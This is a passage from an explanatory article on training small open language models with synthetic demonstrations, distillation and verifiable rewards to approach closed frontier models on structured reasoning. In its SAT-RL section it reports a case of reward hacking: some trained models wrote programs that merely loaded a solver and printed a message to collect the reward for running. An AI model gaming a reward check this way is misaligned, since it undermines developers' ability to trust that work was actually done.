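# Small open models and closed frontier models in AI reasoning: sample efficiency, cost and access

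## What are small open models, closed frontier models and synthetic demonstrations?

A small open model is a language model of up to about 32 billion parameters whose trained weights anyone can download and run on one machine. A closed frontier model is one of the most capable models of its time and is available only through its developer's service. Synthetic demonstrations are worked solutions, written by a stronger model or an ordinary computer program, that developers use to train small models. A small model trained this way sometimes matches closed frontier models on one narrow kind of reasoning task but remains far behind them on broad tests of ability.

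### Parameters, tokens and the two stages of training

A language model is a large mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability to every possible next piece of text. Its parameters, or weights, are the numbers that determine what the function does, and training adjusts them. A model with 27 billion parameters consists of a file of 27 billion numbers and a fairly short program that combines them with the input.

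A token is a piece of text, either a short word or part of a longer one, and is on average about three quarters of an English word. A model writes its output one token at a time, and models that reason at length before answering write a great many. Qwen3.8 27B, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, averaged about 110,000 output tokens per task, the length of a novel, on one broad set of tests, according to Artificial Analysis' *Nanbeige has released Nanbeige4.3-33B scoring 20 on the Intelligence Index* (2026).

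Training has two main stages. In pre-training, the developer adjusts the parameters so that the model predicts the next token across trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code. Most of a model's vocabulary, factual knowledge and general ability comes from this stage. In post-training, the developer trains the model further on far less material, chosen more carefully, such as demonstrations or problems with checkable answers. A recent example is Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which the *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes as the earlier Kimi K3 with much more post-training. It scored 61.2% on the company's own test of long coding tasks, up from 55.95% for Kimi K3. Moonshot also replaced some of the model's internal layers with layers that need less compute, so the gain may not come from post-training alone.

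### Open is not the same as small

Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, calls a model open-weight if its developer releases the trained weights for anyone to download and run. An open-source model also comes with its training data and code, so that others can repeat the work. Nvidia's Nemotron models fall in between, because Nvidia publishes much but not all of the data behind them. Developers of closed models, such as Claude and GPT, don't release the weights. A customer's software can only send text to the model and get text back through an interface.

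Customers who have a model's weights can run it on their own hardware and customize it with their own data, as Amazon (2026) said when it released Ergo, its first open-weight model. Open weights may still come with conditions. Kimi K3's license requires a separate agreement from companies that sell access to the model and pass a revenue threshold of $20 million, as Lambert notes. Nanbeige4.3-33B, from the research team of a Chinese recruitment platform, has the more permissive Apache 2.0 license, which allows use, modification and resale.

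A model's size determines who can run it after downloading it. The memory it needs is roughly its parameter count times the bytes used to store each parameter. At the usual two bytes, the 2.8 trillion parameters of Kimi K3.1 Pro take up 5.6 terabytes. Compressing each parameter to half a byte reduces that to 1.4 terabytes, which is still too much for practically any single machine with consumer graphics cards, as 问舟 (2026) pointed out in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* for the Chinese technology site IT之家. A 27-billion-parameter model needs 54 gigabytes, or 13.5 after the same compression, which a good laptop can hold.

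Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, a design called a mixture of experts. Kimi K3.1 Pro activates about 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters per token, and Alibaba's Qwen4-35B-A3B activates 3 billion of its 35 billion. This reduces computation and makes the model faster, but all the parameters must still be stored because the next token may need any of them. "Small" here therefore refers to the total number of parameters. The limit of 32 billion is a loose convention, since models of 33 and 35 billion parameters also run on a single laptop or desktop machine.

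As of December 2026, the leading closed model is Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models independently, ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second in November. Kimi K3.1 Pro is the leading open-weight model, and Amazon's Ergo is the leading American one. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) puts Kimi about three months behind the closed frontier. Neither of these open models is small. Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, according to Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026).

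So when people say that open models are close behind, they are talking about very large ones. The Intelligence Index, a composite of nine tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge, shows how much this distinction matters. Artificial Analysis (2026) launched the index's fifth version in October, with Claude Opus 5.5 in the lead. The table compares some of the October scores with those of small open models. The score of the smallest, MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B, comes from a note that Artificial Analysis (2026) published on December 2. The score of Qwen4, which Alibaba released on December 4, comes from 智东西's *35B！阿里Qwen4开源首发* (2026), a report in the Chinese technology press.

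| Model | Weights | Total parameters | Intelligence Index v5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | closed | not published | 58 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | open | 2.8 trillion | 46 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | closed | not published | 36 |
| Qwen4-35B-A3B | open | 35 billion | 25 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | open | 27 billion | 20 |
| Nanbeige4.3-33B | open | 33 billion | 20 |
| MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B | open | 15 billion | 11 |

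The gap between the best open model and the best small one (21 points) is larger than the gap between the best closed model and the best open one (12 points). The first gap can be even larger on individual tests. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, where a model must complete practical computing tasks by typing commands, Artificial Analysis measured 67% for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the highest score of any model, open or closed, compared with 30% for Nanbeige4.3-33B and 6% for Qwen3.8 27B.

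In August 2026 the programmer Simon Willison called Qwen3.8 27B "a truly astonishing model". Willison noted in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* (2026) that it scored one point below open models with 753 billion and 1.7 trillion parameters on the version of the index then in use. The October version introduced harder tests, and the model's score fell to 20, while GLM-5.3, the successor to the 753-billion-parameter model, scored 32. Some of the new gap must come from improvements in GLM-5.3, but the harder tests probably account for much of it, because strong and middling models all score near the top on easy tests. Any claim that a small model "matches" a large one must therefore include the name of the test.

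Small open models also improve quickly. Qwen4-35B-A3B scored 25 points, five more than any open model of similar size had scored a month before, and 智东西 reports that no other model under 150 billion parameters has done as well. According to the report's headline, the model runs in 18 gigabytes of memory, about what 35 billion parameters need at half a byte each.

### Structured reasoning

The Intelligence Index tests a broad range of abilities, including a good deal of factual recall, which small models are weak at. Artificial Analysis found that Nanbeige4.3-33B answered 12% of the questions correctly on a test of factual knowledge in the index and declined to answer 71%. Some problems, though, need hardly any outside facts. Structured reasoning is multi-step problem solving with explicit rules or a checkable result. It covers logic puzzles, planning, proofs, mathematics and code, and a seating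 puzzle is about the simplest case.

Ada, Ben, Cleo and Dan sit in a row of four seats, numbered 1 to 4 from left to right.

1. Ada does not sit at either end.
2. Ben sits somewhere to the left of Ada.
3. Cleo and Dan sit next to each other.
4. Dan does not sit next to Ada.

Four people can sit in a row in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 orders. Rule 1 leaves 12 of them, rule 2 leaves 6, rule 3 leaves 2, and rule 4 leaves only the order Ben, Ada, Cleo, Dan.

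A machine can check the answer because each rule translates into arithmetic. Write *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* for the seat numbers of the four people, all different. The rules then become:

- *a* is 2 or 3
- *b* < *a*
- |*c* − *d*| = 1
- |*d* − *a*| ≠ 1

The proposed answer has *b* = 1, *a* = 2, *c* = 3 and *d* = 4, and all four lines hold. If someone proposes Ben, Ada, Dan, Cleo instead, then *d* = 3 and *a* = 2, so the last line fails and the program rejects the answer. The program doesn't have to judge style or plausibility, and no human has to read the answer. A program that checks answers this way is called a verifier. For mathematical proofs the verifier is a proof checker, and for code it is usually a suite of tests.

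As a seating puzzle grows, finding an answer gets harder much faster than checking one. Ten people can sit in 3,628,800 orders and twenty in about 2.4 billion billion, but checking a proposed order still takes a single pass through the rules. A program can also give developers as many problems with known answers as they want by inventing puzzles, trying every order in the smaller ones, and keeping only those with exactly one solution. Developers can't do this for persuasive letters or legal advice, because the only check on those is somebody's opinion.

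Automatic checking has limits. A verifier for seating puzzles checks only the final order, not the argument for it, so a model that guesses will pass one time in 24 on this puzzle, and a model with a muddled argument may pass more often. A test suite for code accepts a faulty program if no test triggers the fault. Proof checkers are stricter because they examine every step.

### Demonstrations and sample efficiency

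A demonstration pairs a problem with a worked solution. For the puzzle above, the solution might run as follows. Ada is in seat 2 or 3. If she were in seat 3, Ben would be in seat 1 or 2, and the two remaining seats would not be next to each other, which breaks rule 3. So Ada is in seat 2 and Ben is in seat 1. That leaves seats 3 and 4 for Cleo and Dan. Dan may not sit next to Ada, so Dan takes seat 4 and Cleo takes seat 3.

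A person could write out a solution like this, but writing a few thousand would take weeks. Demonstrations written by a model or a program are called synthetic. The model that writes them is the teacher, the model that trains on them is the student, and training a student on a teacher's outputs is distillation. Distillation usually uses supervised fine-tuning, a form of post-training in which the student learns to predict the demonstrations token by token. Any step-by-step text the student learns to produce before its final answer is its reasoning trace.

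Sample efficiency is how much performance a model gains per training example. One way to measure it is to find the smallest *n* at which *A*(*n*), the share of new problems a model solves after training on *n* demonstrations, reaches a given target. If a model reaches 80% after 500 examples from one set of demonstrations but needs 5,000 from another, training on the first set is ten times as sample-efficient at that target. The comparison should also include *A*(0), the share the model solves before any fine-tuning. A model that starts at 75% needs to gain only five points to reach 80%, so doing it with few examples is less impressive.

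The number of demonstrations is also easy to confuse with two much larger quantities, the amount of text the teacher wrote and the amount the student learned from. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer fine-tunes a student on 1,000 demonstrations of 8,000 tokens each, or 8 million tokens in total. If the teacher attempted every problem ten times and the developer kept one correct solution for each, the teacher wrote about 80 million tokens, and somebody paid for all of them. Before fine-tuning, the student was pre-trained on, say, 10 trillion tokens, more than a million times the text of the demonstrations. The claim that "a thousand examples were enough" can therefore be true of the fine-tuning but leave out nearly all the text the student learned from and most of what the teacher wrote.

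Two questions follow. Can a small open model trained on synthetic demonstrations match closed frontier models on structured reasoning tasks? And what are the consequences for people and organizations that depend on closed models for such work, whether they use them every day or to generate training demonstrations for their own models?

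## How is a model taught to reason from synthetic demonstrations?

Developers usually follow six steps, in which they choose problems, have a teacher or a program generate solutions, check the solutions, select which to keep, fine-tune the student on them, and evaluate the student on problems it hasn't seen. The puzzle about Ada, Ben, Cleo and Dan is small enough to follow through all six. *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) applies the same steps to real problems.

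### From a problem to a checked solution

A program can generate seating puzzles with exactly one solution. It can also check whether each rule is needed by deleting it and counting the solutions again. The puzzle about Ada and the others needs all four of its rules, because removing any one leaves at least two solutions. Li, Cao and colleagues worked with competition mathematics and programming exercises, which are harder for a program to generate. They took existing collections, had the model GPT-4o-mini rate the difficulty of the mathematics problems, and kept the hard ones.

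The developer then sends the puzzle to the teacher several times, asking it to reason step by step and end with the order. The replies differ because a language model normally picks each token at random, in proportion to its probability. Suppose two of four replies end with Ben, Ada, Cleo, Dan. The third ends with Ben, Ada, Dan, Cleo, and the fourth reaches the length limit before giving an answer. The verifier rejects the third because Dan is next to Ada, and the fourth because it has no answer to check. Li, Cao and colleagues checked mathematics solutions against known answers and tested coding solutions by running the programs. They kept 12,000 mathematics and 5,000 coding solutions from QwQ-32B-Preview, an open reasoning model from Alibaba. They also used a public set of 17,000 solutions from another open model, DeepSeek-R1.

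Two replies to the seating puzzle passed the check, but one of them might read only "Let's try Ben, Ada, Cleo, Dan. That works." The order is right, but the reply doesn't show how to find it. A developer who selects among correct solutions would keep the reply that rules out the other seating orders.

Generating many attempts and keeping only those that pass a check is called rejection sampling. If the teacher solves a problem with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one correct solution in *k* attempts is

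1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

A teacher model that solves a problem 5% of the time has about an 81% chance (1 − 0.95^32) of solving it at least once in 32 attempts. Even a teacher that usually fails can therefore supply demonstrations for hard problems, averaging 20 attempts per correct solution. If it succeeds only once in a thousand attempts, its chance in 32 attempts falls to 3%, so the hardest problems tend to drop out and the remaining set is easier than the original. Keeping every correct solution skews the set further toward easy problems, because 32 attempts produce about 16 correct solutions to a problem the teacher solves half the time but only one or two to a problem it solves 5% of the time. Keeping one solution per problem limits this skew.

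The formula also applies to guesses. In a four-seat puzzle, a teacher that ignored the rules and chose one of the 24 possible orders at random would pick the correct one within 32 attempts 74% of the time, so checking the final order is a poor way to find good reasoning. With ten seats, 32 random guesses succeed on about one puzzle in 113,000, so a correct answer is much better evidence that the teacher used the rules.

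### What fine-tuning rewards

Fine-tuning adjusts the student's parameters to reduce a number called the loss. For one demonstration it is

loss = −Σ log *p*(next token | problem, earlier tokens)

where *p* is the probability the student gives to the token that actually comes next in the demonstration. The sum covers only the solution. As *SODA* (2026), a paper on distilling closed models, describes the standard practice, developers leave out the tokens of the problem, so the student reads the puzzle but isn't trained to write it.

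Suppose the demonstration contains "So Ada is in seat 2", and the student, given everything up to "seat", assigns "2" a probability of 0.5. That token adds −ln 0.5, or 0.69, to the loss. If training raises the probability to 0.9, the token adds only 0.11. A token with a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6, so training makes the biggest corrections at the tokens the student rated least likely.

The loss measures only agreement with the demonstration. If a faulty demonstration put Ada in seat 3, training would make "3" more likely. A student more likely to begin with Cleo and Dan, which is equally valid, has a higher loss than one more likely to begin with Ada. The loss also weights every token equally, so in an 8,000-token demonstration with an eight-token answer, the answer makes up a thousandth of the terms in the sum. *Beyond the Answer* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) adds a second loss, with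 15% of the total weight, that covers only the answer.

Another weakness is that the student practises only on text the teacher wrote. If it later tries to solve a puzzle and wrongly puts Ada in seat 4 at the start, it has to continue from a position that careful demonstrations never reach, and each step may take it further from the correct solution. The AI company Thinking Machines calls this compounding error in *On-Policy Distillation* and considers it most serious for long solutions.

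The last step is to test the model on new puzzles, which must differ from the training puzzles by more than their names, since replacing Ada with Eve changes the text but not the solution. A better test uses more seats or combinations of rules absent from training. Li, Cao and colleagues trained on problems from earlier years of the AIME, an American mathematics competition, and tested on the 2024 problems. Fine-tuning on the 17,000 solutions from DeepSeek-R1 raised the score of the open model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct from 16.7% to 56.7%, while o1-preview, a closed OpenAI model from 2024, scored 44.6%. The competition has only 30 problems, so the fine-tuned model solved 17 instead of five and led o1-preview by three or four. On LiveCodeBench, a larger coding test, the fine-tuned model scored 57.0%, slightly below o1-preview's 59.1%.

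Updating fewer than 5% of the student's parameters produced similar scores, which suggests that the student learned a way of working more than new knowledge. Two other experiments from 2025, LIMO and s1, used about a thousand demonstrations or fewer.

### Three sources of demonstrations

A stronger model is the most flexible source of synthetic demonstrations. It can attempt any problem that can be put into words, and its reasoning traces include false starts and corrections. But it makes mistakes, rejected attempts still cost money, and using a closed model makes developers dependent on its provider.

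Researchers can create demonstrations without a teacher model by using a symbolic solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of constraints. In *SAT-RL*, Sun and Meel (2026) chose 16 kinds of problem, including Sudoku, graph colouring and the travelling salesman problem. For each kind they asked whether a solution exists, what it is, and how many there are. They wrote templates that pair a problem description with a correct program for a solver such as Z3, filled in random numbers, ran the programs and discarded those that took too long. This gave them 1,260 demonstrations for training and 139 for testing.

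For the seating puzzle, such a demonstration would be a program of a few lines that writes the four rules as arithmetic constraints and uses Z3 to find the seat numbers. A student model trained this way learns to translate the puzzle into constraints and use the solver to find the answer. Generating more demonstrations from an existing template costs almost nothing, but somebody must write a new template for each new kind of problem.

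Generated problems can also be easier than their labels suggest. A generator usually sets the difficulty by building a proof of, say, five steps and presenting its premises as the problem, but other proofs may exist. *Certify What You Plant* (Juran, Kachler and Sileo, 2026) checked several published datasets for this. In FLD×2, a collection of logic problems, those with a stated depth of five had a shortest proof of about three steps on average, and only about two steps appeared in every possible proof. In ZebraLogic, whose puzzles resemble the seating puzzle, 71% of the individual answers examined had no step common to every proof. These figures depend on which inferences count as a single step, but they show that a developer who wants five-step reasoning has to check that the problems require it.

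The third source is the student's own attempts. The student tries each problem several times, and the verifier keeps the correct solutions. These are already in the student's own wording, but problems it never solves yield no demonstrations. Li, Shi and colleagues address this by having a second model edit the attempts. It tightens the reasoning in the correct ones and uses the right answer to repair the failed ones. The method keeps a version if an unchanged copy of the student, given that version, produces the right answer with high probability.

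They tested this on Qwen3-8B with MuSiQue, a set of questions that require combining facts from several passages. The table gives the share of exactly correct answers on MuSiQue and on 2WikiMultiHopQA, a similar set that they didn't use for training.

| Training material | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.2% | 51.6% |
| Answers without reasoning | 56.2% | 47.9% |
| The student's own correct attempts, unedited | 42.6% | 52.1% |
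| Edited attempts | 58.4% | 68.6% |

Training on the edited traces beat training on bare answers by only two points on MuSiQue, but by 21 points on the other set. The training recipes differed in how they weighted the examples and the loss, so the reasoning may not account for the whole difference. Still, a developer who had tested only on MuSiQue would have concluded that traces are hardly worth the effort.

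### When the teacher grades the student's text

In on-policy distillation, the student model writes a solution and the teacher model scores each token. This addresses compounding error directly, because the student gets feedback in the situations its own mistakes lead to.

Let *S*(*v*) and *T*(*v*) be the probabilities that student and teacher give to token *v*, after the problem and the text the student has written so far. The reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart they are at that point:

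KL(*S* ‖ *T*) = Σ *S*(*v*) log [*S*(*v*) / *T*(*v*)]

with the sum over all possible tokens *v*. It is zero when the two agree completely. The training objective, as *Correcting or Continuing?* (2026) states it, is to minimise the sum of this quantity over all positions in a solution, averaged over solutions the student writes. The name "reverse" refers to the order. The forward version weights the tokens by the teacher's probabilities instead.

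Suppose the student has written "So Ada is in seat" and gives "2" a probability of 0.3 and "3" a probability of 0.7, while the teacher gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence is 0.3 × log(0.3/0.9) + 0.7 × log(0.7/0.1), or about 1.03. Developers often compute only the log ratio for the token the student wrote. If that was "3", the penalty is log 0.7 − log 0.1, or about 1.95.

Thinking Machines illustrate the method with a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan, which a small Qwen model treated as plain arithmetic. A larger Qwen model scored the solution, penalising the phrases that led to the error but not the wrong final answer, because that answer was predictable from the text before it.

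On-policy distillation gives the student feedback on every token, so it needs much less computing than reinforcement learning. Thinking Machines cite figures from Alibaba's Qwen team, whose 8-billion-parameter student scored 55.0% on AIME 2024 after ordinary distillation. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation reached 74.4% in 1,800. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) lists DeepSeek-V4, GLM-5 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra among the models trained with on-policy distillation. Their teachers are mostly specialised or earlier versions of the same model rather than larger models.

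On-policy distillation doesn't work with every pair of teacher and student models. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* found that the two must reason in compatible ways, and that the teacher, even if it scores higher on tests, must also have abilities the student didn't encounter in its earlier training.

Closed models pose a more basic problem, because the formula requires *T*(*v*) for text that the student wrote. O'Reilly's *Don't Blame the Model* reports that OpenAI provides no token probabilities for its GPT-5 models, that Anthropic has never provided any, and that Google provides them only for the 20 most likely tokens. The tokens that most need a penalty are those to which the teacher assigns a low probability, and these may well be missing from Google's list. The standard form of on-policy distillation is impossible with a service that returns only text.

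Researchers have found substitutes that need only text. In *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) had the teacher solve each problem four times, compare its solutions with the student's eight attempts, and write a list of weighted criteria. For the seating puzzle, one criterion might be showing why Ada can't be in seat 3. The teacher then marked each attempt against the list, and the share of criteria met became the student's reward.

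To compare this with the standard method, Hong and colleagues used an open teacher, Qwen3-30B-A3B, whose probabilities they could read. Across four mathematics competitions, the student, Qwen3-4B, averaged 15.6% before training, 17.3% after plain fine-tuning on the teacher's solutions, 32.8% after standard on-policy distillation and 45.9% after training with the criteria. When attempts were scored by the criteria, a randomly chosen correct attempt outscored a randomly chosen wrong one about 90% of the time, compared with 35% when the score was the probability the teacher gave to the text. A capable teacher can evidently assign a low probability to a correct solution because it's written in an unfamiliar style.

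*EvoOPD* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a closed model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, as the teacher. For each of the student's failed attempts, the teacher located the error and wrote a hint that didn't reveal the answer. If the hint made the student less likely to repeat the tokens around the error, training penalised those tokens more heavily. This raised Qwen3-1.7B's average score on six mathematics tests from 7.8% to 25.0%, compared with 15.8% for reinforcement learning without hints. The teacher processed 187 million tokens. Closed models can therefore be distilled even when their token probabilities are hidden, though it takes more work.

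Plain fine-tuning raised scores by less than two points in both experiments, whereas Li, Cao and colleagues had measured a gain of 40 points on AIME. Much of the gap may be because the Qwen team had already trained its small Qwen3 models on the outputs of larger ones, and because both experiments tested the student models with their long reasoning mode switched off.

### Learning from rewards alone

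Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards requires no teacher. The student tries each problem several times, a verifier scores the attempts, and training makes the tokens of better attempts more likely and those of worse attempts less likely. A common method weights each attempt by subtracting the average reward for all attempts at that problem from the attempt's own reward, then dividing by the standard deviation. Suppose two of eight attempts at the seating puzzle are correct, and a correct order earns 1 and a wrong one 0. Every token in the correct attempts then gets a weight of +1.73, and every token in the others gets −0.58. An attempt that places Ada and Ben correctly but then mixes up Cleo and Dan is therefore penalised on every token, including those for the correct placements.

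If all eight attempts at a puzzle fail, their rewards are equal and the student learns nothing. A student that succeeds on 5% of its attempts will fail all eight 66% of the time. Developers therefore often fine-tune the student on demonstrations first, so that it succeeds often enough to get rewards.

SAT-RL, which Sun and Meel published in October 2026, combines the two. After fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B on their solver-made demonstrations, they trained it on 1,575 puzzles from SAT-Bench, which ask whether a list of conditions can all be true at once. The model writes a solver program, receives the program's output, and answers yes, no or "I don't know". Its reward has four parts:

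- 0.1 for an answer in the required format
- 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know", and slightly less than −1 for a wrong answer, so that guessing loses on average
- 0.1 for a program that runs and uses the assigned solver
- 1 if the formula in the program is logically equivalent to the puzzle's conditions

Accuracy on 525 test puzzles rose from 14.1% to 70.0% after fine-tuning, then to 97.2% after reinforcement learning. Claude Sonnet 5, a closed model from Anthropic, scored 93.0%. The training took about a day on eight graphics cards. Much of the gain from fine-tuning must come from learning the answer format, because random guessing gets half of such questions right and the untrained model gave a readable answer less than 20% of the time.

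The demonstrations were still essential, because reinforcement learning alone reached only 54.9% accuracy, barely better than chance. Without the equivalence reward, accuracy fell to 91.2%, and some of the model's programs only loaded Z3 and printed a message saying so, which was enough to earn the reward for running. On Enigmata, a collection of other kinds of puzzle, SAT-RL raised accuracy from 33.9% to 59.9%, below Claude Sonnet 5's 72.5%.

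### Targeted demonstrations

Demonstrations are targeted if they address a known weakness of the student model, at a difficulty it can learn from and in a form it can imitate.

A developer can find a student model's weaknesses by sorting its mistakes by type. If the student handles "to the left of" but fails on "next to", the generator should produce more puzzles that use "next to". But the cause of a mistake isn't always obvious. Juran and colleagues found that the open model gpt-oss-120b made more errors on FLD×2 as the proofs got longer, but many of the longer problems also contained general rules worded with "something" or "somebody", which the model misread as statements about a single case. Training on longer proofs wouldn't have fixed that misreading. Changing only the misread word, for instance to "everything", raised accuracy on the affected problems from 59% to 66%, though the improvement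 is uncertain because the study covered just 161 problems.

A student model learns little from problems it already solves, but training it only on hard problems can hurt its performance. When Juran and colleagues trained a small Qwen3 model only on problems with long proofs, it wrongly answered that no conclusion followed on half of the FLD×2 problems that had one. Adding problems with short proofs prevented this.

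Li, Cao and colleagues found that seven of the eight students they trained improved noticeably, but to different degrees. Students that rarely solved a problem even in many attempts gained little from the demonstrations, which suggests that fine-tuning mostly makes a student reliable at what it can already do occasionally. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, solved fewer than 10% of a set of olympiad problems given eight attempts at each, and fine-tuning barely helped it.

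The form of a solution can determine whether training on it helps. Training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on short, textbook-style solutions lowered its score on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, from 84.8% to 70.4%. Training it instead on 4,618 long traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, which include doubts, checks and changes of approach, raised the score from 84.8% to 89.2%.

To find out which features of the long traces mattered, Li, Cao and colleagues damaged the traces and trained a new copy of the student on each damaged version. Some changes altered the content of individual steps, and others altered which steps appeared or their order. The table gives the average score on four mathematics tests.

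| Traces used for training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 56.7% |
| Correct and unaltered | 66.3% |
| Wrong final answers | 63.1% |
| 50% of digits replaced at random | 64.2% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| Words such as "wait" removed | 63.0% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| All steps deleted, final write-up kept | 49.5% |
| All steps replaced with steps from other problems | 44.5% |

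Traces that led to wrong answers were almost as useful as correct ones. Using them lowered the score by 3.2 points, of which 2.5 came from three problems on AIME 2024. Shuffling the steps wiped out the whole gain, even though every sentence was still there. This is probably because the loss trains the student to predict each token from the ones before it, and in a shuffled trace the preceding step no longer leads to the next. A student trained on such traces learns the phrases but not how the steps connect. Over 92% of its solutions opened with a word like "Alternatively" or "Wait", before there was anything to reconsider.

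The results of *Language Models Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025) support a narrower claim than the paper's first subtitle, "Structure, not content, is what matters!", which the published version dropped. Traces with only random digits ruined the student model's performance, so content does matter at the extreme. Moderate damage to the structure was also no worse than damage to the content. With a third of the steps shuffled, deleted or replaced, the average stayed between 62.3% and 63.7%. A developer can therefore tolerate a fair number of arithmetic errors in the demonstrations, as long as most steps follow from the ones before.

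## How few demonstrations are enough?

A few hundred demonstrations can be enough if the student is a 32-billion-parameter model that already knows a lot of mathematics. A 7-billion-parameter student was still improving on many tests at around a million demonstrations. Both findings come from 2025 experiments. The scores are now out of date, but papers published in 2026 still cite the experiments as evidence on sample efficiency.

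### LIMO and its 800 examples

In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 800 mathematics demonstrations. The model's score rose from 16.5% to 63.3% on AIME 2024 and from 79.4% to 95.6% on MATH500. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 44.6% and 85.5% on the same benchmarks. These figures come from the second version of the paper. The first version reported 57.1% on AIME 2024 with 817 demonstrations, the number that later papers such as *DGPO* (2026) cite.

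Ye and colleagues began with tens of millions of problems and dropped every one that a small mathematics model solved within four attempts. A stronger model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, then attempted each remaining problem 32 times, and the researchers kept the 2,125 that it solved one to three times.

Three open models, including DeepSeek-R1, wrote several solutions to each of these problems. The researchers scored the solutions with a formula that gave 30% of the weight to length, 25% to tentative words such as "perhaps", 25% to connectives such as "therefore", and 20% to words such as "check" and "verify". They took the best solution to each problem and kept the 800 highest-scoring problem-solution pairs.

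A formula that counts words could easily give a muddled argument a high score, so Ye and colleagues tested it. They took 500 problems with several correct solutions each, sorted the solutions into five grades by score, and trained a copy of the student model on each grade. Copies trained on higher grades did better on both AIME 2024 and MATH500. But longer solutions get higher scores, so the top grade probably contained the most text, and length may explain part of the result.

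The choice of problems mattered too. Training on 500 past AIME problems gave 51.5% on AIME 2024, a 16-point gain from changing only the problems. Past AIME problems resemble the test, but the same student model also scored 91.2% on MATH500 without training on any of its problems, so resemblance can't fully explain the gain.

To see how few examples would be enough, the researchers ranked all 2,125 problems by the quality of their best solution and trained on the top 400, 800, 1,200, 1,600 and 2,000. The table leaves out the 1,600-problem run.

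| Training examples | AIME 2024 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.5% | 79.4% |
| 400 | 57.5% | 94.8% |
| 800 | 63.3% | 95.6% |
| 1,200 | 64.2% | 95.4% |
| 2,000 | 69.6% | 95.8% |

The number of demonstrations needed depends on the target score. On AIME 2024, a developer who wants 57% needs 400 examples and one who wants 69% needs about 2,000. Scores there did not show the early plateau that Ye and colleagues see, since going from 800 to 2,000 examples added 6.3 points, slightly more than going from 400 to 800. They are right about MATH500, where the student model had few problems left to solve.

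### s1 and its 1,000 examples

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) used the same student and 1,000 examples. They collected 59,029 questions, mostly in mathematics, and had a closed Google model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, write a solution to each. After discarding faulty records, they removed every question that either of two Qwen2.5 models could solve, which left 24,496. They then drew the 1,000 from 50 subjects, favouring questions with long solutions.

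Only 53.6% of the 1,000 solutions were correct. The researchers accepted this because they wanted the student model to learn the process of reasoning. Their choice is consistent with Li, Cao and colleagues' finding that traces with wrong answers are almost as useful as correct ones.

Fine-tuning raised the score on AIME 2024 from 26.7% to 50.0%. Budget forcing then raised it to 56.7%, close to the teacher's 60.0%, by using more computation per answer and no additional data. When the model would otherwise stop reasoning, the software blocks the marker that ends the trace and adds the word "Wait", so the model continues and often rechecks its work.

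Muennighoff and colleagues also trained the student on all 59,000 examples. It scored 53.3%, compared with 50.0% for the selected 1,000 and 36.7% for 1,000 chosen at random. They concluded that the other 58,000 examples offered no substantial gain, even though training on everything took 394 GPU hours instead of seven. But the 3.3-point gain over the selected 1,000 is one problem, with a 95% confidence interval of −13 to +20 points. The result is therefore consistent with the extra examples adding nothing or adding six correct answers.

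A week after publishing s1, the team replaced Gemini's solutions to the same 1,000 questions with solutions from DeepSeek-R1. Without budget forcing, the model trained on the new solutions scored 50.0% on AIME 2025, compared with 26.7% for the original.

### Why a million examples can still help

*OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict both results. It appeared at the ICLR conference as *Data Recipes for Reasoning Models* (2026). The team ran more than 1,000 experiments on how to choose questions and solutions. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1.2 million examples from mathematics, code and science, and on a sample of 100,000 of them. GPQA Diamond, in the last row of the table, is a set of 198 graduate-level science questions.

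| Test | Before fine-tuning | 100,000 examples | 1.2 million examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 15.0% | 54.3% | 69.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 8.0% | 41.0% | 53.3% |
| LiveCodeBench, 2023–24 problems | 36.2% | 43.7% | 64.5% |
| MATH500 | 70.8% | 89.0% | 90.0% |
| GPQA Diamond | 24.6% | 51.0% | 53.7% |

The last 1.1 million examples raised the student's scores by 12 to 21 points on the harder mathematics and coding tests, but by only one point on MATH500. Guha and colleagues also found that more data did not improve scores on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge.

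The size of the student explains much of the apparent conflict. When Ye and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models of different sizes on their 800 examples, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 2.5% on AIME 2024 and the 72-billion-parameter model scored 68.3%. The 7-billion-parameter student reached almost exactly the same score as the larger model after training on 1.2 million examples, so on this test more data made up for being a tenth of the size. A 2026 review, *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, also observes that the smallest fine-tuning sets work best on larger models.

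The two sets of results also agree better if one looks at the gain per doubling of the data. Suppose the score grows roughly as

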